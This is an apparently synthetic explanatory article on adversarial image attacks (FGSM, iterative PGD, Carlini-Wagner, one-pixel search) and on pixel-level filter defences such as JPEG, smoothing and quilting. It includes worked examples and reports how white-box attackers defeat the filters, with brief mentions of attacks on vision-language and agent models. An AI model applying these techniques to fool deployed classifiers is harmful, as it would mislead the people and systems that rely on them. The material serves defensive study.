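# Filtering adversarial images before classification, and how the success of the filter is measured

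## Adversarial images and the gradient attacks that make them

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered by a small, computed amount so that an image classifier mislabels it, even though the classifier labelled the original correctly. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures is the perturbation, and it is usually too faint for a person to notice. Some defences filter or rebuild each picture before passing it to the classifier. Whether such a filter works depends a good deal on how the attacker computed the perturbation and how large it is.

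In its survey of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that an attacker can compute such examples for neural networks by following gradients. Classifiers have improved greatly since then but are still vulnerable. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents a gradient attack that works on several vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures in words) and uses only the part of the model that encodes the image. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that closed-source models are vulnerable too.

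### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a greyscale picture as one number per pixel and a colour picture as three. Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). Researchers often divide by 255 so the values run from 0 to 1.

The classifier is a fixed function of this list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a neural network as passing the numbers through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability.

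The loss, J(x, y), measures how wrong the network is on a picture x with true label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

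The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which has one entry per pixel. The sign of each entry shows whether brightening (positive) or darkening (negative) the pixel raises the loss, and its size is the rate of change. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, gives all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore find the harmful direction for every pixel with very little computation.

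Most measurements in this field use three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and ship, with 10,000 of the pictures used for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers mostly use the 1,000-class version from the annual contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that this version has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images.

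### The size of a perturbation

Write the perturbation as δ = x′ − x, where x′ is the altered picture. Carlini and Wagner define the three measures of its size in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one changes.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|.

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can give very different measures of the same change. In a greyscale picture of 1,024 pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. Shifting every pixel by 8/255 gives an L0 of 1,024 and an L∞ of only 0.031, but an L2 of almost exactly 1. The two changes are almost the same size by L2, although the first is a white dot that anyone can see and the second is a faint grain. Carlini and Wagner accept that none of the three is a perfect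 measure of what people perceive.

Most of the attacks below work under an L∞ limit. The attack budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, and any number of pixels may change. Papers state ε on different scales. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write ε = 16 for 16 brightness levels out of 255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write ε = 0.3 for MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, with pixels between 0 and 255. The MNIST budget is by far the largest of the three, at about 76 levels out of 255. Current work avoids confusion by writing ε as a fraction. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks at 4/255 and 8/255.

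Kurakin and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 16/255 of the brightness range or less in most of their experiments, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. No classifier could identify the original picture after that, so results with limits that large are meaningless.

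### One step along the gradient

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the gradient of the loss for the true label, and keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker then changes every pixel by ε, up where the sign is plus and down where it is minus. Finally, the attacker clips any value outside the permitted brightness range to the nearest limit, so that the result is still a valid picture.

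An L∞ budget lets the attacker change each pixel by up to ε, regardless of how much the other pixels change. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the attacker could ignore the sizes of the gradient entries and use only their signs, because the best attack would change every pixel by the full ε, including those that affect the loss only slightly.

A linear classifier shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that a classifier for greyscale pictures of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels computes the score

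s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b

and outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A certain picture of a cat scores 0.25, so 0.25 is its margin, the distance by which the score would have to fall before the label changed. The attacker has a budget of 8/255. Darkening every pixel that has a positive weight and brightening every pixel that has a negative one lowers the score by

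(8/255) × 0.01 × 1,024 ≈ 0.32

which takes it from 0.25 to about −0.07. The label is now "dog", though no pixel has moved by more than about 3% of the brightness range. (The sum assumes that no pixel was already so close to black or white that it had no room to move.) A budget of 7/255 would also have been enough; 6/255 would not.

Random noise of the same strength, which moves each pixel up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, typically shifts the score by only about 0.01 because most of the effects cancel. The adversarial perturbation therefore works because its signs match the signs of the weights, and hardly at all because of its visible strength. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n pixels, an average weight size of m and a maximum change of ε per pixel, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. For a 64 × 64 picture with weights of the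 same size, the shift would be nearly 1.3.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. The evidence is mixed. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original to adversarial pictures on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the logit of the wrong class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces that make up a network's function. It found that the original and adversarial pictures lay on different pieces and that the function had more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. Both findings can be right, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight. The linear example explains how invisible changes add up, but it is not a full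 theory of deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to change the pixels of MNIST images by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. This raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a type of deep network, to 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are essentially either black or white.

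### Many small steps

The gradient at the original picture is a reliable guide only close to that picture. An attacker who takes several small steps can compute a fresh gradient at each one. Kurakin and colleagues proposed this as the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the permitted brightness range. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" sets α to one brightness level and, with ε also measured in brightness levels, uses ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever is fewer. A budget of 8/255 therefore gets 10 steps and a budget of 16/255 gets 20, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε.

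They compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM cut accuracy by half even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets reduced it very little further until ε passed 32/255. BIM produced more effective adversarial images than FGSM at budgets below 48/255, and its finer perturbations did less visible damage to the images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts from an explicit statement of the attacker's problem: among all perturbations within the budget, find the one that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible. The update is

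xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

where Π is a projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget the projection amounts to clipping each pixel, so this is the BIM step again. What changes is the starting point. PGD begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it repeatedly from different starts and keep the best result.

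On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels from its original value, but the projection limits the change to 8. A network they had trained on adversarial images to make it resistant labelled 56.1% of test pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. All three attacks had the same budget, so the budget alone does not determine how strong an attack is.

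To test whether a better search could find much more damaging perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This is good evidence for the networks they tried, but it depends on the gradients being informative. Some filters have no usable gradient, so an attacker must find a way to compute gradients through the filter or approximate them.

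### The smallest change that suffices

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the size of the perturbation and try to maximise the classifier's loss within that limit. Another approach is to look for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) formulates this as minimising the L2 size of δ, subject to the classifier giving x + δ a chosen wrong label and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is generally infeasible for a neural network, so attackers approximate the solution.

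DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and an even smaller fraction on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation δ plus a penalty c · f(x + δ), where x is the original image and f reaches zero only when the wrong class has the highest logit. It searches for the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds.

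These near-minimal perturbations leave the picture just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance may push it back. Even rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels could weaken Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, so they adjusted the rounded pictures where necessary before counting a success. Their attack also has a confidence setting, κ, which sets the margin by which the wrong class must win. A higher κ requires a larger perturbation but makes it harder to undo.

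### What a filter has to do

A filter is a function g that takes in a picture and returns a picture. Adding it before a classifier h changes the system's output for a picture x from h(x) to h(g(x)). In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) say g should remove the perturbation, keep enough of the picture for the classifier to label it correctly, and continue to work when the attacker has information about the defence.

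In the linear example, the attack lowered the cat's score by 0.32, to −0.07. The filter can restore the label "cat" without recovering the original picture exactly, because cancelling a little over a fifth of that drop brings the score back above zero. But nobody knows in advance which pictures an attacker has altered, so the filter has to treat them all alike, and it will blur or discard some real detail. If this lowers the unaltered cat picture's score by more than 0.25, the filter has caused an error with no attacker present. A smaller drop is enough to misclassify pictures whose scores start closer to zero. The defence success rate, the usual measure of a filter, counts only repaired adversarial images and leaves out this damage to unaltered ones.

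Not every disturbance stops an adversarial image from fooling a classifier. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or the angle. A large fraction of the images still fooled the classifier.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows both the classifier and the filter. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier, including its weights, but does not know that images are filtered before they reach it. A black-box attacker knows neither the classifier nor the filter.

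Guo and colleagues use "grey-box" in this sense, while NIST uses it for any attacker whose knowledge is between full and minimal, including one who knows a network's design but not its weights. NIST's white-box category explicitly includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind.

Black-box attackers can train a substitute network, compute adversarial images on it and send those to the target, because an image that fools one network often fools another. They can also query the target and use its answers to make adversarial images, and NIST notes that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. White-box attackers are rarer in practice, but testing against them shows how well a defence holds up in the worst case.

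When evaluating a filter, the most important difference is between grey-box and white-box tests. In a grey-box test, the attacker computes the perturbation for the classifier h alone. The tester then runs the perturbed image through the filter g and the classifier together, h(g(x)), which the attacker had no chance to optimise against.

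## Filters applied to every pixel

The oldest filters come from ordinary image processing and apply one fixed rule to the whole picture. They assume that perturbations are faint and fine-grained, while the shapes that identify an object are large. When that is true, a filter can remove much of the perturbation without losing much of the picture. Nearly all the results below come from grey-box or black-box tests, in which the attacker did not know about the filter.

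### Rounding the brightness levels

Bit-depth reduction cuts the number of brightness levels a pixel can have. Pixels usually have 8 bits, which allow 256 levels, and i bits allow 2ⁱ. To reduce a pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale to i bits, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1.

With 3 bits there are eight levels, spaced 255/7 ≈ 36.4 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. If an attacker raises a pixel by 8, rounding removes the change unless a rounding threshold lies between the old and new values. When pixel values are spread evenly, this happens in 8 cases out of 36.4, so the change grows to about 36 in 22% of pixels and vanishes in the other 78%.

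This helps less than it seems to, because the average shift is still 8 (22% of 36). The linear classifier from the previous section scored the adversarial cat at −0.07. Rounding errors mostly cancel over 1,024 pixels, so the score after a 3-bit filter would still be about −0.07, give or take 0.01, and the label would still be "dog".

Rounding works better when pixel values are not spread evenly. MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white, and a 1-bit filter sets every pixel to black (0) or white (1), with a cutoff at 0.5. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, pixels that started below 0.2 or above 0.8 cannot cross that cutoff. With this filter, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on attacked digits from 54% to 92% for FGSM, and from 0% to 100% for an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Accuracy on unattacked digits fell by 0.1 percentage points.

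### Smoothing

A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of a small window around it, typically 3 × 3. If a perturbation moves each pixel up or down by 8 at random, independently of its neighbours, the average of nine such shifts has a standard deviation of 8/√9 ≈ 2.7, so the filter removes two-thirds of the noise. A checkerboard of +8 and −8 shrinks further, to less than 1. But if all nine pixels move up by 8, their average does too, and the filter removes none of the perturbation.

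A mean filter therefore removes more of a perturbation that changes quickly from pixel to pixel. In the linear classifier, the attacker's changes follow the signs of the weights. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, only each pixel's own change, which makes up a ninth of the average, reliably matches the sign of its weight after filtering, and the drop in the cat's score shrinks from 0.32 to about 0.036. If the signs agree over broad areas, almost the whole drop remains. An attacker can also make a perturbation smooth on purpose, as Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) do in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* by smoothing the gradient before taking its sign.

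Averaging damages edges. Where a dark area of brightness 50 meets a bright one of 200, a 3 × 3 mean filter turns the two pixels at the border into 100 and 150. Filtering can blur the thin pole that an agent has to see and balance in one task from *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that control simulated machines from images. Gaussian blur, which gives nearer pixels more weight in the average, also damages edges, but less.

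The median filter takes the middle value of the window instead of the average. If eight pixels have brightness 100 and an attacker has turned the ninth white, the mean is 117 but the median is still 100. The filter therefore suits L0 attacks, which change a few pixels a great deal. On CIFAR-10, four such attacks reduced the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' classifier to 0%, and a 2 × 2 median filter raised it to between 76% and 88%. The filter also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5.6 points. Non-local means, which averages similar small patches from a wider area, lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points but raised accuracy to only 11% under the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

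The bilateral filter tries to smooth without blurring edges. Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, compute the new value of pixel p from the pixels q in its window:

I′(p) = (1/W) · Σ exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² / 2σᵣ²) · I(q)

The first exponential gives more weight to nearby pixels, the second to pixels of similar brightness, and W is the sum of the weights. If σᵣ is 30 brightness levels, the second factor is 0.97 for a brightness difference of 8, but about four millionths for a difference of 150 across a sharp edge. The filter therefore smooths out faint grain on each side of the edge and hardly mixes the two sides.

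Ratzlaff and Li first tuned the filter by hand for each image and recovered the original label for 94% to 99% of adversarial images, across five attacks and three ImageNet networks. This is an upper limit that no deployed system could count on, because tuning a filter until the right label appears requires already knowing the label. They then trained a small network to choose the settings. This raised the accuracy of Inception v3 from 0.2% to 71.6% under PGD and from 30.1% to 71.0% under FGSM, but lowered it from 78.8% to 71.7% on clean images. Most of the adversarial images used to train the small network came from the same attacks, which probably helped.

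### JPEG and other frequency filters

JPEG compression was designed to save space by discarding detail that people barely notice. Shaham and colleagues set out its steps:

1. Convert the picture from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Reduce the resolution of the colour channels.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine (the discrete cosine transform).
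4. Divide the strength of each pattern by a constant and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Pack the resulting numbers without further loss.

Information is lost only in steps 2 and 4. Suppose the constant for a fine pattern is 20. If the original lacks the pattern and the attacker adds it with a strength of 6, then 6/20 rounds to zero and the addition disappears. But if the original contains the pattern at a strength of 208, adding 6 raises it to 214, and the decompressed picture has 220 instead of 200. JPEG can therefore enlarge a perturbation, just as bit-depth reduction can. Lower quality settings use larger constants.

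Shaham and colleagues compared JPEG with other filters that rewrite a picture as a sum of patterns and drop some of them. A low-pass filter weakens the fine waves. Wavelet methods use patterns confined to one part of the picture, and either keep a coarser version of it or shrink the weak patterns towards zero ("soft-thresholding"). Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the patterns that account for most of the variation. In grey-box tests with 1,000 pictures and Inception v3, JPEG mostly did as well as the others or better. The filters differed a good deal in clean cost:

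| Filter | Accuracy on clean pictures | Clean cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | – |
| Wavelet soft-thresholding | 91.1% | 4.5 |
| Coarser wavelet version | 90.1% | 5.5 |
| JPEG, quality 23 | 88.3% | 7.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 10.1 |
| PCA on the whole picture | 79.6% | 16.0 |
| PCA on patches | 73.0% | 22.6 |

They had picked the settings that worked best against grey-box attacks, which partly explains why the costs are so high.

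A Wiener filter, an old signal-processing tool, needs an estimate of how strong the perturbation is at each frequency. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They found that perturbations had grid-like patterns in their frequencies. These patterns depended on the network but hardly on the picture or the type of attack. Their filter multiplies each frequency by S/(1 + S), where S is the power of the picture at that frequency divided by the power of the perturbation. It keeps 90% of a frequency where S is 9 and 20% where S is 0.25. To estimate S, the defender first has to attack the network on many pictures and average the results.

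JPEG compression remains a common baseline. In *PDA* (2026), it raised the accuracy of vision-language models under attack from 0.25 to 0.51 on one test set and from 0.45 to 0.68 on another. *MissClick* (2026) presents an attack on models that find the right place to click on a screenshot. When the attacker was unaware of the filter, JPEG at quality 75 and a light Gaussian blur each cut the attack's success rate from about 75% to below 21% on one model, and from 73% to below 17% on another. JPEG lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 points on the first model and by less than 1 point on the second.

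JPEG compression helps only if it is applied after the attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) applied FGSM to already compressed pictures. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, fell to 8.5%, compared with 23.4% when they attacked uncompressed pictures with similar visible distortion. They argue that compression discards information and leaves a clean picture closer to the boundary between labels, so a smaller perturbation can change its label. Compressing an adversarial image can remove the part of the perturbation that moved it across that boundary.

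### Feature squeezing as a filter and as a detector

Xu and colleagues use the term "feature squeezing" for filters that merge many slightly different pictures into one. They tested bit-depth reduction, median smoothing and non-local means against eleven attacks, using 100 correctly classified pictures from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier was a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The table gives the MobileNet's accuracy in per cent for five of the attacks. The last column gives its accuracy on clean pictures, including ones it misclassifies without a filter, so that column is not directly comparable with the others.

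| Filter | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, L0 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 69.7 |
| 4 bits | 5 | 4 | 44 | 84 | 38 | 68.0 |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 22 | 28 | 72 | 81 | 85 | 65.4 |
| Non-local means | 10 | 25 | 57 | 87 | 43 | 65.4 |

The filters work well against the more complex attacks but poorly against the two simplest, FGSM and BIM, even though FGSM changed each pixel by at most about 2/255 here and BIM by at most about 1/255. Xu and colleagues suspected that the filters do worse because FGSM and BIM make larger perturbations, but their measurements do not support this for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM's perturbations were smaller than those of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack in both L∞ and L2, yet the 4-bit filter restored accuracy to only 29% under BIM, compared with at least 69% under Carlini-Wagner. Perturbation size therefore cannot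 fully explain the difference, and they left the question open.

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, also found that simple filters work poorly against FGSM. They tried six filters on 500 pictures with a nominal budget of only 0.13 brightness levels out of 255. The best filter recovered 52% of the pictures for ResNet-50, a widely used larger network, and 26% for MobileNetV2. They take the gap as a sign that networks built for phones are harder to protect with filters. This fits the MobileNet results above, but they compared only three networks.

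Xu and colleagues did not recommend using any of these filters alone as a defence. An attacker who knows about the 1-bit filter can set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. People see a plain grey square, but the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

Xu and colleagues proposed a detector instead. It classifies each picture before and after filtering and adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, giving a score between 0 and 2. If a two-class network gives "dog" 0.95 before filtering and 0.10 after, the score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70. A clean picture should score near 0, because filtering barely changes its probabilities. With several filters, the detector uses the largest score. It rejects the picture if the score exceeds a threshold, which they set so that no more than 5% of the clean pictures used for calibration would exceed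 it.

| Pictures | Filters | Successful adversarial images detected | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, median | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These are averages over all the attacks, and the detector again did worse on some of them. It caught only 21% of successful FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. For BIM, it caught 55% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet.

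Xu and colleagues also tested an attack on MNIST by someone who knows about the detector and searches for a picture that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. With no limit on the changes, the attack succeeded on 68% of pictures, but the changes often made the digits unrecognisable. When the researchers clipped the finished perturbations to 0.3, success fell to 1%. This is a weak test, because an attacker who searched within the limit from the start might have done much better. Randomly varying the cutoff of the 1-bit filter reduced the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%, but aiming the attack at three cutoffs at once raised it to 47%.

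### Cropping, total variation and quilting

Guo and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction to 3 bits and JPEG compression at quality 75. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) still uses these settings as baselines. Guo and colleagues also tested three filters that change the picture more drastically.

In cropping and rescaling, the system cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels out of a 224 × 224 picture, enlarges each to full size, classifies them all and averages the predictions. The perturbation is still there, but the attacker computed it for particular positions and a particular scale. After the enlargement, the network applies different weights to each change than the attacker planned for.

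Total variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. Let M be 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. The filter then looks for the picture z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps z close to the input x at the chosen pixels. The second, the total variation, measures how much z changes between neighbouring rows and columns:

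TV(z) = Σ ‖row i − row i−1‖₂ + Σ ‖column j − column j−1‖₂

with the sums taken over all rows, columns and colour channels. The constant λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, fixes how strongly the filter prefers smoothness. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck.

In a picture one row high, the values 100, 108, 92, 108, 100 have a total variation of 8 + 16 + 16 + 8 = 48, and a flat row has none, so removing the ripple reduces the second term. A sharp edge, 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, has a total variation of 150, and spreading it into a gradual slope from 50 to 200 would leave the total unchanged. The second term therefore favours removing faint ripples but not blurring edges, whereas a mean filter would blur them.

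Image quilting rebuilds the whole picture from patches of clean ones. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from clean ImageNet training pictures. The filter replaces each patch of the incoming picture with a similar one from the collection, picked at random from the ten nearest in most of the experiments. Where patches overlap, it cuts along the line that leaves the least visible seam. The result contains none of the pixels the attacker altered, but those pixels still influence which clean patches the filter picks.

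### The ImageNet experiments of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that labelled 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. They used FGSM, BIM with ten steps, DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, and plotted accuracy against the size of the perturbation. They measured size as the L2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the picture, averaged over all pictures. In a picture of medium brightness, a value of 0.06 means a typical change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner produce near-minimal perturbations, so Guo and colleagues enlarged them to reach the larger sizes. For Carlini-Wagner, they multiplied the finished perturbation by a constant, which is probably a weaker attack than a new search with the larger size allowed.

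They first placed the filters in front of the unchanged network, in a grey-box setting. Without a filter, FGSM succeeded 80–90% of the time and the other attacks almost every time. The network labelled 40–60% of the adversarial images correctly with cropping, and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, but it was already poor on clean images.

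Part of the problem was that the network had been trained on random crops but had never seen quilted or smoothed pictures. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on filtered pictures and tested them on the old adversarial images. This is a black-box setting because the attacker had computed those images on the original network. Accuracy rose sharply for every filter. The best system combined cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting with a different network, Inception-v4. Its accuracy was 75.1% on clean pictures and between 70.4% and 71.5% under the four attacks.

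They then gave the attacker the retrained networks but kept the filters secret, so the setting is grey-box again. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a perturbation size of 0.06. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained on pictures filtered the same way as the test pictures.

| Attack | Cropping, grey-box | Total variation, grey-box | Quilting, grey-box | Quilting, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
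| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 65.5 |
| BIM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 65.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 64.1 |

The last two columns use the same filter and the same kind of network. Accuracy with quilting drops 5 or 6 points when the attacker has the wrong network and 30 to 39 points when the attacker has the right one, which means that much of its black-box success depended on the attacker not knowing the weights. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak in this grey-box test. For comparison, a network trained on FGSM images and used without a filter scored 69.2% under FGSM but only 5.1% under BIM and 1.8% under DeepFool.

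Guo and colleagues argued that a filter is most likely to remain effective if attackers cannot account for it when designing an attack. Attackers can compute gradients through a median filter, so they expected it to be a weak defence. Total variation minimisation, by contrast, involves solving an optimisation problem, and quilting chooses abruptly between patches, a step that has no useful gradient. Both also involve randomness, so the attacker has to find one perturbation that works across the range of images the filter might produce.

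The argument was reasonable in 2017, but the experiments could not test it because no attacker in them knew about the filter. It failed within months, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described an attack through the filters that cut accuracy to 0% for the strongest filter, at a perturbation size of only 0.01. The accuracies in the table are no longer useful as measurements of security, but they still show how the filters perform against an attacker who does not know about them.

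## Filters applied only to selected pixels

Filters that treat every pixel alike also damage pictures that nobody has attacked. If an attack depends on only a few pixels, a filter could change those and leave the rest of the picture alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service*, also hoped to save computation this way, because they wanted a defence for small connected devices. This approach works only if the attack depends on a few pixels and the defender can find them.

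### Attacks on a few pixels

In a one-pixel attack, a single pixel carries everything by construction. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker give one pixel any colour at all. To find the pixel and the colour they used differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining them. A candidate here is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation it builds a rival for every candidate from three others, a, b and c, picked at random:

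v = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

If a is (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b is (20, 16, 100, 60, 30) and c is (14, 8, 140, 20, 50), the rival is (13, 16, 180, 60, 80). The attacker tries the rival on the picture and keeps it if it does better than the old candidate, for example if the classifier gives the true class a lower probability. The search runs for up to 100 generations. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but no gradients, so it also works on classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see.

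Changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 23% to 35% of the correctly classified pictures in the standard CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the network. FGSM succeeded on more than 90%, but it changed all 1,024 pixels. Attackers who can alter more than one pixel do much better. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a test in which an existing gradient-based attack could set up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, to any value. The attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to 30.5%.

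A filter can completely undo a change to a single pixel if it is applied to that pixel. Suppose an attacker turns one pixel white in an area where every pixel has a brightness of 100. Replacing the white pixel with the average of its eight neighbours restores its original value of 100.

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, list a selective filter that successfully defended against 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. It makes a denoised copy of the whole image, compares the two patch by patch, and replaces only the patches where enough pixels differ strongly. Morshed and colleagues caution that researchers have tailored many such defences to CIFAR-10's tiny images. In larger images, it may be harder to isolate the altered pixels without harming the image.

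Even when only one pixel has been altered, a defender who looks for sensitive pixels may pick the wrong one. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) took successful one-pixel attacks and applied the same change to a random adjacent pixel. The change still fooled the classifier in 31% to 33% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% at a random pixel in the picture. They concluded that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the small areas of the picture that each feed one unit of the network, rather than in individual pixels. If a filter mistakenly picks a neighbour of the white pixel, it replaces a correct value of 100 with an average of 119 and leaves the white pixel unchanged.

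### Attacks on every pixel

FGSM and PGD, by contrast, change nearly every pixel slightly. In the linear example from the first section, the attack lowered the cat's score from 0.25 to −0.07, and each of the 1,024 pixels contributed only about 0.0003 to the drop. A filter that restored ten pixels perfectly would raise the score by 0.003. It would have to restore 228 pixels, more than a fifth of the picture, to get the label "cat" back.

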